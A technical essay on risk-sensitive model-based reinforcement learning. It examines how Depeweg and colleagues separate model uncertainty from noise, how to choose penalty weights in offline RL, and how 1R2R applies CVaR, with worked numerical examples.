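For each step, the program arranges the costs in a table with one row per model and one column per rollout. The average of all entries estimates the expected cost. As in the nested sampling described earlier, the variance of the row means estimates the epistemic risk, and the average variance within rows estimates the aleatoric risk. Suppose there are two models with two rollouts each. The first model gives costs of 1 and 3, and the second gives 5 and 7. The row means are 2 and 6. Dividing by one less than the number of values, the variance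 of the row means is 8 and the variance within each row is 2.

The policy is also a neural network, and the dynamics model and cost function are differentiable, so the program can compute how each policy parameter affects $J$ and adjust the parameters by gradient descent. On the industrial benchmark, Depeweg and colleagues used $M=50$ and $N=25$, which gives 1,250 rollouts of 100 steps for each starting state. Depeweg reports that training took about 18 hours on a single processor.

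### Summing the risk over steps

The ordinary criterion penalises the standard deviation of the total cost, whereas this one adds up the risks of the individual steps. Depeweg and colleagues chose the sum because it is stricter: low risk at every step implies low risk in total, but not the reverse. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of steps, including each step with itself, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. It follows that

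$$\sigma(C)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(c_t),$$

with equality only if the costs of all the steps rise and fall together. The same bound holds for the weighted version, whatever the weights.

*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, an earlier workshop paper by Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), gives a related reason. A model may be wrong at every step and still predict the right total cost. If it overestimates the cost by 5 at one step and underestimates it by 5 at the next, the errors cancel, and a criterion based on the total does not detect that the simulated and real systems behave differently.

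The extra strictness affects noise much more than model error. In the earlier 100-step example, each step has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the model's error is the same at every step and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares the penalties with and without the model error.

| Penalty | With the model error | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total cost | 14.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
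| Sum over steps, $w_E=1$, $w_A=1$ | 100.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Sum over steps, $w_E=1$, $w_A=0$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum over steps, $w_E=10$, $w_A=1$ | 141 | 100 | 41 |

Independent noise mostly cancels in the total cost but adds up in full in the sum over steps, while a persistent error adds up in full in both. With equal weights, a model error that accounts for half the variance of the total cost therefore barely changes the sum over steps. With weights of 10 for model uncertainty and 1 for noise, the penalty is ten times the standard deviation of the total cost, with or without the error. The ratio of 10 is the square root of the number of steps, so it depends on the horizon, and it would be smaller if the errors persisted for only part of the rollout.

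This is a good argument for separate weights in a criterion of this form. It also affects how to read the experiments, which use equal weights as the conventional baseline. That baseline penalises the standard deviation of each step's cost, so it may be much less sensitive to model error than the textbook criterion, which was not among the baselines.

### Epistemic risk as expected model bias

Depeweg and colleagues show that the expected value of the model bias $b(\pi)$ defined earlier equals the epistemic risk summed over steps, if the true system is itself a network of this kind whose weights $W_{\text{true}}$ are drawn at random from the fitted posterior $q(W)$.

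The predicted cost is the average of $\mathbb E[c_t\mid W]$ over the posterior. If the truth is a draw from the same posterior, the gap between the real and predicted cost is the distance between a random draw and its own mean, and the expected square of that distance is a variance:

$$\mathbb E[b(\pi)]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{W_{\text{true}}\sim q}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb E[c_t\mid W_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb E_{q}[c_t]\bigr)^2\Bigr]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Var}_W\bigl(\mathbb E[c_t\mid W]\bigr).$$

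For example, if two equally plausible models predict costs of 10 and 14, the overall prediction is their mean, 12. This is off by 2 whichever model is true, so the expected squared gap is 4. The variance of 10 and 14 is also 4 (dividing by two rather than one, since these are all the candidates).

With $w_A=0$, the criterion adds up standard deviations, while the expected bias is a sum of variances, so the two don't quite match. The 2017 derivation by Depeweg and colleagues fits the penalty better because it defines model bias with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. The expected absolute gap at a step is at most the standard deviation, so the penalty with $w_E=1$ is an upper bound on the expected bias. The bound is fairly tight. If the candidates' average costs are normally distributed, the expected absolute gap is about 80% of the standard deviation.

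The assumption that the truth is a draw from the posterior is stronger than it looks, because it makes the predicted average cost right on average for every policy, including one the optimiser picked for its low predicted cost. A designer who cared only about average cost would then do best to minimise the predicted cost without a penalty. The derivation therefore explains why epistemic risk measures how far the real cost may stray from the prediction, but not why penalising it would lower the real cost. If a penalised policy reliably costs less in reality than an unpenalised one, either the assumption is false or the optimiser minimised the predicted cost poorly.

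There are good reasons to expect the assumption to fail. The fitted posterior is only an approximation, and its epistemic part can vanish with the wrong inference method, as the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) examines another difficulty with these networks, that different combinations of weights and latent inputs can explain the same data equally well. A standard variational method reproduced the training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately. The paper's own training method came closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo split. Depeweg lists the effect of these approximations as an open problem.

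Even a flexible network can be systematically wrong, and Jiménez and colleagues found that epistemic estimates miss such errors. The derivation's "expected model bias" therefore leaves out the bias that all the candidate models share.

### Noise in the epistemic estimate

As with single predictions, noise inflates the epistemic estimate because the variance of the row means includes $1/N$ of the noise variance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) proves this for nested simulations in general. The calculation below, which applies this result to the risk criterion, is new and does not come from Depeweg and colleagues.

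In one step of the 100-step example, the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.01. With $N=25$, the noise left in each row mean has a variance of 0.04, so the epistemic estimate has an expected value of 0.05, four fifths of which comes from noise.

In the criterion, the leak acts like a hidden noise weight. Writing $E_t$ and $A_t$ for the true epistemic and aleatoric risks, the expected value of the estimate under the square root is

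$$w_E^2\Bigl(E_t+\frac{A_t}{N}\Bigr)+w_A^2A_t=w_E^2E_t+\Bigl(w_A^2+\frac{w_E^2}{N}\Bigr)A_t.$$

A designer who sets $w_E=5$ and $w_A=0$ with 25 rollouts per model therefore still penalises noise, with an effective weight of $5/\sqrt{25}=1$. This effective weight grows in proportion to $w_E$.

To correct the estimate, the program subtracts the average within-row variance divided by $N$:

$$\hat E_t=\hat\sigma^2(\text{row means})-\frac1N\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat\sigma^2(\text{row }m),$$

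where each $\hat\sigma^2$ divides by one less than the number of values. In the two-by-two table above, this gives $8-2/2=7$. Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, proved that an estimator of this kind is unbiased under mild conditions. (Zhang and Chen print the formula without the division by $N$, which would give −0.95 in the example with an epistemic variance of 0.01.) For deep reinforcement learning more generally, *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives unbiased estimates of both parts from two draws of the posterior.

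The correction removes the bias but not the sampling error. With 50 models, 25 rollouts each and normal distributions, the corrected estimate in the example has a mean of 0.01 and a standard error of about 0.01. It comes out negative roughly one time in six, and the program then has to replace it with zero before taking the square root, which reintroduces a little bias. This is still much better than the uncorrected estimate, which is typically off by about 0.04.

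Using more rollouts per model would also help, but it is an inefficient fix. For an uncorrected estimate, Zhang and Chen derive the best way to divide a fixed budget between models and rollouts. With the variances in the example, their formula would divide the 1,250 rollouts into about five models with 230 rollouts each, which is too few models to estimate well anything that varies between them.

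A designer could also reduce the leak at its source by running every candidate with the same $N$ sequences of random numbers. Noise that affects all the candidates alike then shifts every row mean by the same amount and drops out of their variance. The program should not subtract the correction in that case, because it assumes independent draws. Zhang and Chen found a similar conflict with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads random draws evenly over their range. This method can reduce the bias of the plain estimate but can also spoil the corrections unless the number of rollouts per model grows with the budget.

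### The industrial benchmark

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulated systems. One was the industrial benchmark, with the batch of data described earlier, which leaves most of the state space unvisited. They trained the network on 30,000 transitions and optimised policies over 100 steps, with $w_E$ between 0 and 5 and $w_A$ set to 0, 2, 3 or equal to $w_E$. They then ran each policy in the real simulator and recorded its average cost and model bias.

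A third baseline, besides the policies with no penalty and with equal weights, measured risk without a probabilistic model. It used an ordinary neural network for the dynamics and penalised the distance from each simulated state to the nearest recorded data, which were summarised as cluster centres to reduce computation.

The policy with no penalty did badly on both measures. As $w_E$ increased, model bias fell and the average cost rose. The trade-off between the two was best with no noise penalty ($w_A=0$). The nearest-neighbour baseline showed the same pattern with a worse trade-off. It differs in both its dynamics model and its risk measure, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the trade-off worse.

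In the 2017 experiments on the same benchmark, the policy trained without a penalty had a real average cost of roughly 190 per step, and the prediction was off by 30 to 40 at a typical step. The penalised policies had average costs of roughly 168 to 180, and their predictions were off by only 4 to 9. Even the most cautious penalised policy had a lower cost than the policy that ignored risk, and the lowest cost was about a tenth below that policy's.

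By the argument above, this improvement is evidence that the true system does not behave like a draw from the posterior. So are the predicted standard deviations that Depeweg and colleagues plot, which are at most about 20 per step, well below the unpenalised policy's actual error of 30 to 40. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from one simulated system, which may be an unlucky draw. But the candidates seem to have been too similar in the places where the optimiser took the unpenalised policy. Penalising their disagreement still kept the policy away from those places, so the estimate of model uncertainty was useful even though it seems to have been too small.

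Depeweg and colleagues also compared 100 real rollouts from one starting state for three policies. With $w_E=4$ and $w_A=0$, the predicted and real average costs were close, and the real cost was lower than without a penalty. With $w_E=0$ and $w_A=4$, the costs varied less between rollouts, and the model bias was slightly higher. The two weights therefore had different effects, each in the intended direction, which is the most direct evidence that separating model uncertainty from noise is meaningful on this system.

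The leak complicates the result for $w_A=0$ because these policies still penalised noise. With 25 rollouts per model and $w_E$ up to 5, their effective noise weight was as high as 1. Noise weights of 2 and 3 made the trade-off worse, so a corrected estimate might have done slightly better, but nobody has tested this.

### The wind turbine

The other system was a modified version of HAWC2, a wind turbine simulator. The batch had only about 5,000 transitions, from a controller that made small changes around a neutral action. The system is very noisy because the future wind is unpredictable. The effects of actions are also hard to learn because the state has many more variables than the action. Depeweg and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and tried values of $w_E$ up to 10, with $w_A$ at 0, 2.5, 7.5 or equal to $w_E$.

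The best trade-offs here came with $w_A=7.5$. Depeweg explains that the noisy regions are where turbulence strongly affects the average cost, so avoiding noise is a good heuristic for this problem. If the controller that collected the data had visited these regions, the candidate models would make similar predictions there, and the epistemic penalty would not keep the policy away.

This explanation is incomplete, because the expected cost in the criterion should already include the effect of turbulence. If the model predicted that effect correctly, the policy search would avoid costly noise without a noise penalty. A noise penalty can lower the real average cost only if the model underestimates the cost of noisy states or the optimiser gets stuck on a poor policy. Such an underestimate is plausible with 5,000 transitions and a large state. The network may also have modelled some of its own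 errors as noise, as in the parabola example, in which case the noise penalty partly penalised model error.

The size of the effects supports this reading. On the industrial benchmark, the plotted policies' squared model bias ranges from about 100 to 500 per step. On the wind turbine, it ranges only from about 3,100 to 3,300, so changing the weights barely affected it. A squared bias of 3,200 means the predicted cost was typically off by about 57 at each step, compared with an average cost of about 915. The candidate models probably shared most of this error, so penalising their disagreement could not remove it.

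The dynamics model also draws a new latent input at every step, independently of the one before, although a real gust can last for several steps. Depeweg identifies this independence as a weakness of the model for systems that change over time. The effects of a lasting gust on the turbine can build up in a way that the effects of the simulated noise do not, which would be another reason for the model to underestimate the cost of turbulence.

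Policies trained with the separately weighted criterion, including those with equal weights, have average costs between about 912 and 920, a range of less than 1%. The thesis reports no error bars or repeated training runs for either system, so the ranking of the weights on the wind turbine could be partly due to chance. The nearest-neighbour baseline did clearly worse, with costs of about 925 to 940 and a squared bias of 4,000 to 6,000.

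### Low bias, low cost and safety

Both experiments measure a policy's average cost and model bias. The epistemic penalty is itself an estimate of model bias, so a larger $w_E$ should reduce the measured bias almost by design. When it does, as on the industrial benchmark, the result shows that disagreement among the candidates tracks their real error well enough to guide the choice of policy. It doesn't show that the policy is better, because a policy that imitated the controller that generated the data would also have low model bias but bring the operator no improvement.

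Low bias is still useful because an operator deciding whether to install a new policy on a turbine has only the predicted cost to judge it by, and a policy with a reliable prediction is easier to approve. But this benefit must be weighed against the added cost from the penalty. The real cost is the more independent measure of success, and the evidence that the epistemic penalty improves it is a drop from about 190 to below 180 on one simulated system. The evidence for *separate* weights is weaker, because it rests on comparisons with an equal-weights baseline that is insensitive to persistent model error. Depeweg and colleagues also identified the best weights using results from the real simulator, which an operator with only a batch of logs could not do.

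The 2017 paper calls a policy safe if its average performance in the real system is close to the prediction. A policy could meet this narrow definition and still damage the turbine once a month, if the model predicted the damage and the cost function made it worthwhile. Neither experiment set a limit on dangerous states or counted how often a policy entered them.

The experiments also didn't test safe exploration. An existing controller had collected all the data before the policy search began, the search took place inside the model, and the finished policy ran in the simulator only for evaluation. The results therefore don't show how much damage an agent with this criterion would do while gathering its own data. The penalty on model uncertainty would also keep such an agent away from the places where new data would be most informative, a conflict that doesn't arise with a fixed batch.

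Later methods for batch data still use a penalty, but mostly don't weight model uncertainty and noise separately. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), they typically penalise each simulated state and action using a measure of model uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. Each penalty is calculated from one prediction at a time, whereas Depeweg and colleagues' epistemic risk includes the effect of earlier errors on later costs. Ni and colleagues point out that the variance of an ensemble's predictions combines model uncertainty with noise, and that different papers have interpreted such penalties as covering noise, model uncertainty or both. Where the penalty uses the total variance, its single coefficient gives $w_E$ and $w_A$ the same value.

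## Choosing the weights and the form of the penalty

In Depeweg and colleagues' two experiments, the best results came with no noise penalty on one simulated system and a large one on the other, so a designer can't copy the weights from one system to the next. The right weights depend on how often the policy will run, how much harm a single run can do and what data the designer can use for tuning.

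### How often the policy will run

Suppose an operator installs one policy and runs it $n$ times. Let $\sigma_E$ be the standard deviation of the policy's expected cost across the candidate models, and $\sigma_A$ the standard deviation that noise adds to the cost of one run. Because noise partly cancels over repeated runs and model error does not, the average cost per run has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar C)=\sigma_E^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n}.$$

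With $\sigma_E=0.3$ and $\sigma_A=1$, noise dominates a single run and model uncertainty dominates a hundred.

| Runs | Standard deviation of the average cost | Epistemic share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 99% |

An operator who cares only about this average should set $w_A=w_E/\sqrt n$, which is a tenth of $w_E$ for 100 runs. This ratio applies to a penalty on the total cost of a run. Depeweg and colleagues' criterion adds up the risks of individual steps, which already overstates independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt T$ in a run of $T$ steps. The ratio there would be $\sqrt{nT}$, so for 100 runs of 100 steps $w_A$ would be a hundredth of $w_E$. (This assumes that noise is independent from step to step and that the model's error lasts for the whole run.)

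The argument for tolerating noise doesn't hold when a single run can do grave harm. If a turbine catches fire on its third run, there are no later runs to offset the loss. A disaster with a probability of 0.001 per run has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 runs, even if the average result is good. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. Rigter makes the same point about regulators, who would want evidence that the car avoids catastrophe even in unlikely situations. The argument also requires the noise to be independent between runs. A storm hits every turbine in a wind farm at once, so averaging over the turbines doesn't remove its effect.

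### Penalties that reject a better policy

In the earlier example, a weight of 2 on the standard deviation made the agent prefer a certain cost of 10 to a gamble that never costs more than 8. Much smaller weights can cause the same fault. Suppose one policy always costs 1, and another costs 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The second has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$, so it scores $0.9+0.3w$. If $w$ exceeds 1/3, the agent prefers the first policy, even though the second never costs more. No positive weight rules out this fault, because if the second policy costs nothing with probability $q$, the threshold is $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which is about 0.1 for $q=0.01$ and approaches 0 as $q$ does.

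Splitting the variance doesn't fix this. Suppose the old policy has an average cost of 1 under all ten candidate models, while a new policy has an average cost of 1 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth. The new policy is at least as good under every candidate, yet the criterion ranks it below the old one whenever $w_E$ is above 1/3. A designer who penalises disagreement can therefore reject an improvement only because the models disagree about its size.

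Majumdar and Pavone call the missing property *monotonicity*, which means that if one policy costs no more than another in every outcome, its risk must not be higher. They picture risk as the deposit that a certification agency would demand before a robot may operate. It would make no sense for the agency to demand a larger deposit for a robot that never costs more than another. Monotonicity is one of six axioms they adapt from finance, and CVaR satisfies all six.

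Two other measures avoid the fault. *Exponential utility* scores a policy by $\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E[e^{\theta C}]$, where a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to high costs. *Upper semideviation* replaces the standard deviation with the root mean square of the amounts by which costs exceed the mean, where a cost below the mean contributes zero. It is monotone if its weight is at most 1. The table applies each measure to the policy above, where the certain cost scores 1, and to a policy that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise.

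| Criterion | Cost of 1 or 0 | Cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus standard deviation | 1.20 | 32.6 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 0.995 | 32.6 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Exponential utility, $\theta=0.01$ | 0.90 | 314 |

CVaR gives a certain cost of 1 the same score as a cost that is either 1 or 0, because the worst 10% of outcomes have a cost of 1 in both cases. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the best average among them.

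The measures differ more on the rare disaster. CVaR gives 10 for the worst 10% of outcomes, 100 for the worst 1% and 1,000 for the worst 0.1%, because a larger fraction averages the disaster with more harmless outcomes. The designer therefore has to choose a fraction that suits the disasters they fear. Exponential utility is very sensitive to $\theta$, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the score from 314 to 1.7. Changing the units of cost has the same effect as changing $\theta$, which violates another of the six axioms.

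### Disasters missing from the rollouts

The designer would need to know the exact distribution of costs to calculate the scores in the table. In practice, a program estimates the scores from rollouts, and Depeweg and colleagues used 1,250 per starting state on the industrial benchmark. If the rollouts are independent, a disaster with probability 0.001 per rollout has a $0.999^{1250}\approx0.29$ chance of appearing in none of them. If it appears in none, all four criteria give the dangerous policy a score of 0. A 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once requires about 3,000 independent rollouts.

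The rollouts are not fully independent, because each of the 50 candidate models generates 25 of them. Suppose the disaster is possible in only 1% of candidate models, and in those it happens with probability 0.1 per run. The overall probability is still 0.001, but the disaster is now missing from all 1,250 rollouts about 63% of the time, mostly because the program never draws a model in which it can happen. A policy search that draws new rollouts at every update will eventually sample the disaster, but it may get almost no signal from most updates.

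The logs can also miss a rare disaster. The 30,000 transitions in that experiment equal 300 runs of 100 steps, and a disaster with a probability of 0.001 per run has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of them. A model trained on logs without the disaster has no example of it to learn from. A designer who knows of the danger has to add it to the cost or set an explicit limit, because they cannot rely on a penalty on simulated spread to reveal it.

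### Uncertain states and uncertain costs

Depeweg and colleagues penalise the spread of predicted costs, but many later methods penalise the spread of predicted states, and the two penalties can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a boiler overheats above 100 degrees, which incurs a cost of 1,000. Under one policy, the predicted temperature is 50 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. Under another, it is 99.8 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1. A penalty on the state's standard deviation is 50 times larger for the first policy, although that policy's cost is almost certain to be zero. If temperatures are normally distributed, the second policy has a 2.3% chance of overheating, so its cost has a standard deviation of about 149.

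Cost penalties can also miss uncertainty that matters. The canoeist's cost depends only on his distance from the falls, so uncertainty about his position across the river adds nothing to the penalty at that step. His position across the river determines the current he will meet, so the uncertainty affects the cost one step later, but the penalty leaves it out if the rollout ends first.

Vlastelica, Blases and colleagues (2023) defend state penalties in *Mind the Uncertainty* because they want one model to serve several tasks, and uncertainty in the cost becomes meaningless when the task changes. They call the noise penalty "perhaps the most questionable case", since it assumes that noisy states are hard to control. The assumption held in their test maze, where the shortest route crosses a bridge over lava in random gusts of wind. Without a noise penalty, the agent reached its goal in 58%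 of 50 runs. Increasing the penalty's weight raised this to 96%, but increasing it further made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly and earned less reward. Noise and danger occur in the same place in the maze, whereas in the boiler example a state penalty would push the policy towards the danger.

State penalties also depend on units, because a position in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same position in metres. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, divide each variable's variance at each step by its average in earlier rollouts. This makes the variables comparable but removes the normal growth of uncertainty along a rollout. They tested the penalty on balancing a pole on a cart, after deleting all training data in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side. The penalty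 reduced both the time the agent spent in the region with no data and the reward it earned, and the weight controlled the trade-off. Their variance includes some noise, as they acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a weight on model uncertainty.

### What offline methods penalise

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) give the most thorough comparison of penalties for fixed datasets in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. To test whether a penalty detects when a policy exploits the model's errors, they trained policies without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' model-generated steps in the true simulator. They then compared each penalty with the model's actual error.

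MOPO, a widely used offline method, penalises the largest noise variance that any ensemble member predicts. D4RL's robots have deterministic dynamics, which makes this an odd choice for them, but the penalty's rank correlation with the error was still 0.73 on a one-legged hopper and 0.58 on a two-legged cheetah. This is probably because variance heads absorb misfit, as in the parabola example, and so partly measure model error. The ensemble's total standard deviation, which combines disagreement and predicted noise, did slightly better, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.61.

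This total weights both parts of the variance equally, but its success is not evidence against separate weights. Lu and colleagues note that offline model-based work had so far covered only deterministic environments, and separate weights are meant mainly for noisy ones. Without real noise, both parts of the variance can only reflect model error, so adding them may give a better estimate of that error.

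The penalties also detected large model errors better than they detected distance from the data. A penalised policy can therefore visit states outside the data where the model still predicts well, whereas a penalty on distance alone would discourage it from doing so.

### Tuning on the real system

A weight of zero lets the policy exploit the model's errors. With an infinite weight, the reward has no effect and the agent only stays near its data, which amounts to imitation if the data come from an expert, as *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) points out.

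The range of useful weights can be narrow. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) varied the weight on disagreement. With weights of 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With weights of 2 or more, the policy was too cautious.

The range also differs between tasks. Lu and colleagues used an automated search to choose the weight, the type of penalty, the rollout length and the number of models for each of 12 datasets. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. Some of this variation comes from the penalties' different scales, but even among the six datasets where the search selected the ensemble standard deviation, the best weights ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. Tuning raised the average normalised score from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2.

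Such a search has to score each setting in the true environment, which defeats much of the purpose of learning from a fixed batch. On a real turbine, it would mean running policies whose weight may be too low. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, report that researchers often tune offline methods this way without documenting how many trials they used. They retested ten methods with an explicit budget of trials. On tasks other than locomotion, MOPO and two other model-based methods, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that overfit the locomotion tasks on which researchers had developed these methods.

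### Tuning from recorded data

A designer who can't use the real system needs some signal other than predicted cost to choose the weight. Predicted cost nearly always favours a weight of zero, because a policy search without a penalty minimises exactly that prediction. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows this on a simulated four-legged robot, where a larger weight brought predicted and actual rewards closer together but lowered the predicted reward.

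One option is to fix the size of the penalty instead of the weight. Lu and colleagues let the program adjust the weight during training to keep the average penalty near a target of 1. With that target and 20-step rollouts on all 12 datasets, the average score was 49.0, which is 43% above MOPO's, even though MOPO's settings were searched separately for each environment. The method also cancels any constant error in the scale of the disagreement, such as one caused by the scale of a network's initial weights. But the target is itself a setting. Choosing the better of two setups for each dataset raised the average score to 57.8, and that choice again required the true environment.

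*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes a two-stage method in which the designer first tunes the ensemble until its error on recorded data is small and roughly equal to the disagreement among its members. The designer then trains a policy for each setting of the planner and keeps the policy with the highest median return across rollouts in the ensemble members. In 18 of 28 tuning tasks, the median had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the true return. The lack of such a correlation in the other ten tasks is a concern for safety-critical use, and so is evaluating a policy in models it may have learned to exploit.

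The first stage provides a useful warning. On the simulated cheetah, error and disagreement didn't match when the dataset was small, and the return estimates were unreliable. In a noisy system, however, the error on recorded data includes the noise. A designer who matched disagreement to that error without subtracting the noise would inflate the epistemic estimate and lose the separation that the weights rely on. The error is also measured only on states in the data, so a good match there is little evidence of a good match on new states.

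Comparing the settings with a different kind of model reduces the risk of rewarding exploitation. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, did this with sensor logs from a Canadian water treatment plant. Their model predicts the next state by looking up similar recorded ones, so all its transitions come from the logs. They built five versions, each leaving out a different fifth of the data, and judged every setting by its worst rank across the five. The lookup models generally recovered the correct ranking, while neural networks did poorly and their rollouts tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. The settings were learning rates for an agent that only predicts sensor readings, so the result may not extend to penalty weights. A lookup model also can't evaluate actions absent from the logs, which are the ones a low weight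 would allow.

If a few real trials are acceptable, offline scores can at least shorten the list of candidates. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, the policies' own value estimates clearly separated good policies from bad ones. It shortlists the top five and suggests that an operator could run candidates on different days and keep the best. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) uses real trials to choose the dynamics model instead. With interaction equal to 1–2.5% of the training data, it improved on offline selection. For a batch of 30,000 transitions, that would be 300 to 750 steps, or three to eight runs of 100 steps. Even that is too many if one bad run could wreck the plant.

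### Comparing the resulting policies

Average cost alone can't show whether a risk penalty worked. A comparison should also report the tail cost, such as the CVaR of the worst 10% of real runs, and the number of safety violations. Both need many runs, since with 100 runs this CVaR is an average over only ten. If none of the 100 runs has a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and it takes about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

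Picking a policy by its best result is especially misleading. Jackson and colleagues found a group of policies for the hopper with a lower average return than others but a higher maximum. When a tuner tried each policy once, trying more policies raised the chance of preferring one of these *distractor policies*. Jackson and colleagues' protocol therefore counts every test run against a budget, then judges the chosen policy by its true average return.

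Separate weights give the designer more settings to try, which makes the best result look better by chance. If the weights made no difference and results varied only by chance, the best of six settings would look about 1.3 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 24 about 1.9. A search over six values of $w_E$ and four of $w_A$, 24 settings in all, would then seem to beat a search over six values of a single weight. To prevent this, the designer can give both criteria the same number of trials and retrain the best setting for each with new random seeds. Lu and colleagues average the last ten training checkpoints instead of choosing the best one, since an operator without access to the real system couldn't tell which checkpoint was best.

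Even running many seeds on one simulator doesn't measure epistemic risk directly, because the simulator has one set of true dynamics and every run shares the same gap between the model's prediction and reality. More runs measure that gap more precisely but don't show how large it would have been on another system that fits the same logs. To test $w_E$ properly, a designer would have to repeat the whole procedure, from fitting the model to running the policy, on several simulated systems with different dynamics and several batches of data from each.

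## Applying one risk measure to both uncertainties

Weighting model uncertainty and noise separately requires a designer to estimate two quantities and tune two weights. The alternative is to pool the uncertainties and apply one risk measure to the total. An operator may not care whether a model error or a chance gust wrecked a turbine, since the loss is the same. Pooling also doesn't require the dynamics model to separate the two uncertainties accurately. The data constrain the total spread of outcomes much better than its division into model uncertainty and noise, and a penalty on the total still covers any model misfit that a variance head has counted as noise.

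*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) introduces 1R2R, an offline method that uses risk aversion both to keep the policy near the data and to avoid noise. Earlier methods for risk-averse offline learning used a separate technique for each.

### How 1R2R works

The program trains seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out data. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Simulated rollouts start from recorded states and last one or five steps. At each step:

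1. The policy picks an action.
2. The program draws ten candidate next states from the ensemble as a whole, so the candidates differ because of both disagreement and noise.
3. It ranks the candidates by value, the current estimate of the total reward from that state onward.
4. It shifts probability towards the low-value candidates and draws the next state from them. For the CVaR of the worst half, each of the five worst candidates gets a probability of 1/5 and the others get zero.

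The policy and the value estimate then learn from equal numbers of simulated and recorded transitions. If the candidates for an action vary widely, the worst half has a low average value, so the policy learns to avoid that action.

Rigter and colleagues work out the penalty for a simple case. Suppose the members' mean predictions are normally distributed around $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, each member adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the value function $V$ is a straight line with slope $K$ near $\mu_0$. The CVaR of the next state's value, for the worst fraction $\alpha$, is then

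$$V(\mu_0)-k_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2},\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)^2},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\alpha$. For the worst 10%, $k_\alpha$ is about 1.755. With a slope of 2, $\sigma_E=0.3$ and $\sigma_A=0.4$, the penalty is $1.755\times2\times0.5\approx1.76$, and swapping the two standard deviations would not change it.

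This applies the equal-weights penalty to the value of the next state instead of the cost of the current step. Because of the slope $K$, uncertainty counts only to the extent that it affects future reward. Uncertainty about the canoeist's position across the river therefore counts immediately, because the value of a position already reflects the current he will meet there.

### Removing one part at a time

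To find out which parts of 1R2R matter, Rigter and colleagues tested two variants. One used a single model, so it was averse only to noise, and the other used the full ensemble but had no risk aversion. One task was to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate varied randomly, where waiting for a better rate earns more on average but sometimes ends badly. The other was to choose doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied randomly. In the table, 0 is the average reward of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert, and the ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds.

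| Version | Currency: CVaR, worst 10% | Currency: average | HIV: CVaR, worst 10% | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1R2R | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 78.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 1.9 |
| Single model | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 47.3 ± 12.4 | 64.3 ± 17.0 |
| No risk aversion | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 99.7 ± 1.3 | 41.2 ± 21.9 | 56.7 ± 30.1 |

On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the CVaR and cut the average reward by about a fifth. Nearly all of this came from aversion to noise, since the single model has no disagreement to penalise. The ensemble added only 2.7 points, about 1.7 standard errors. On the HIV task, the gaps were larger but amounted to only 1.2 to 1.3 standard errors, because results varied so much between seeds. The full method was clearly more consistent on that task.

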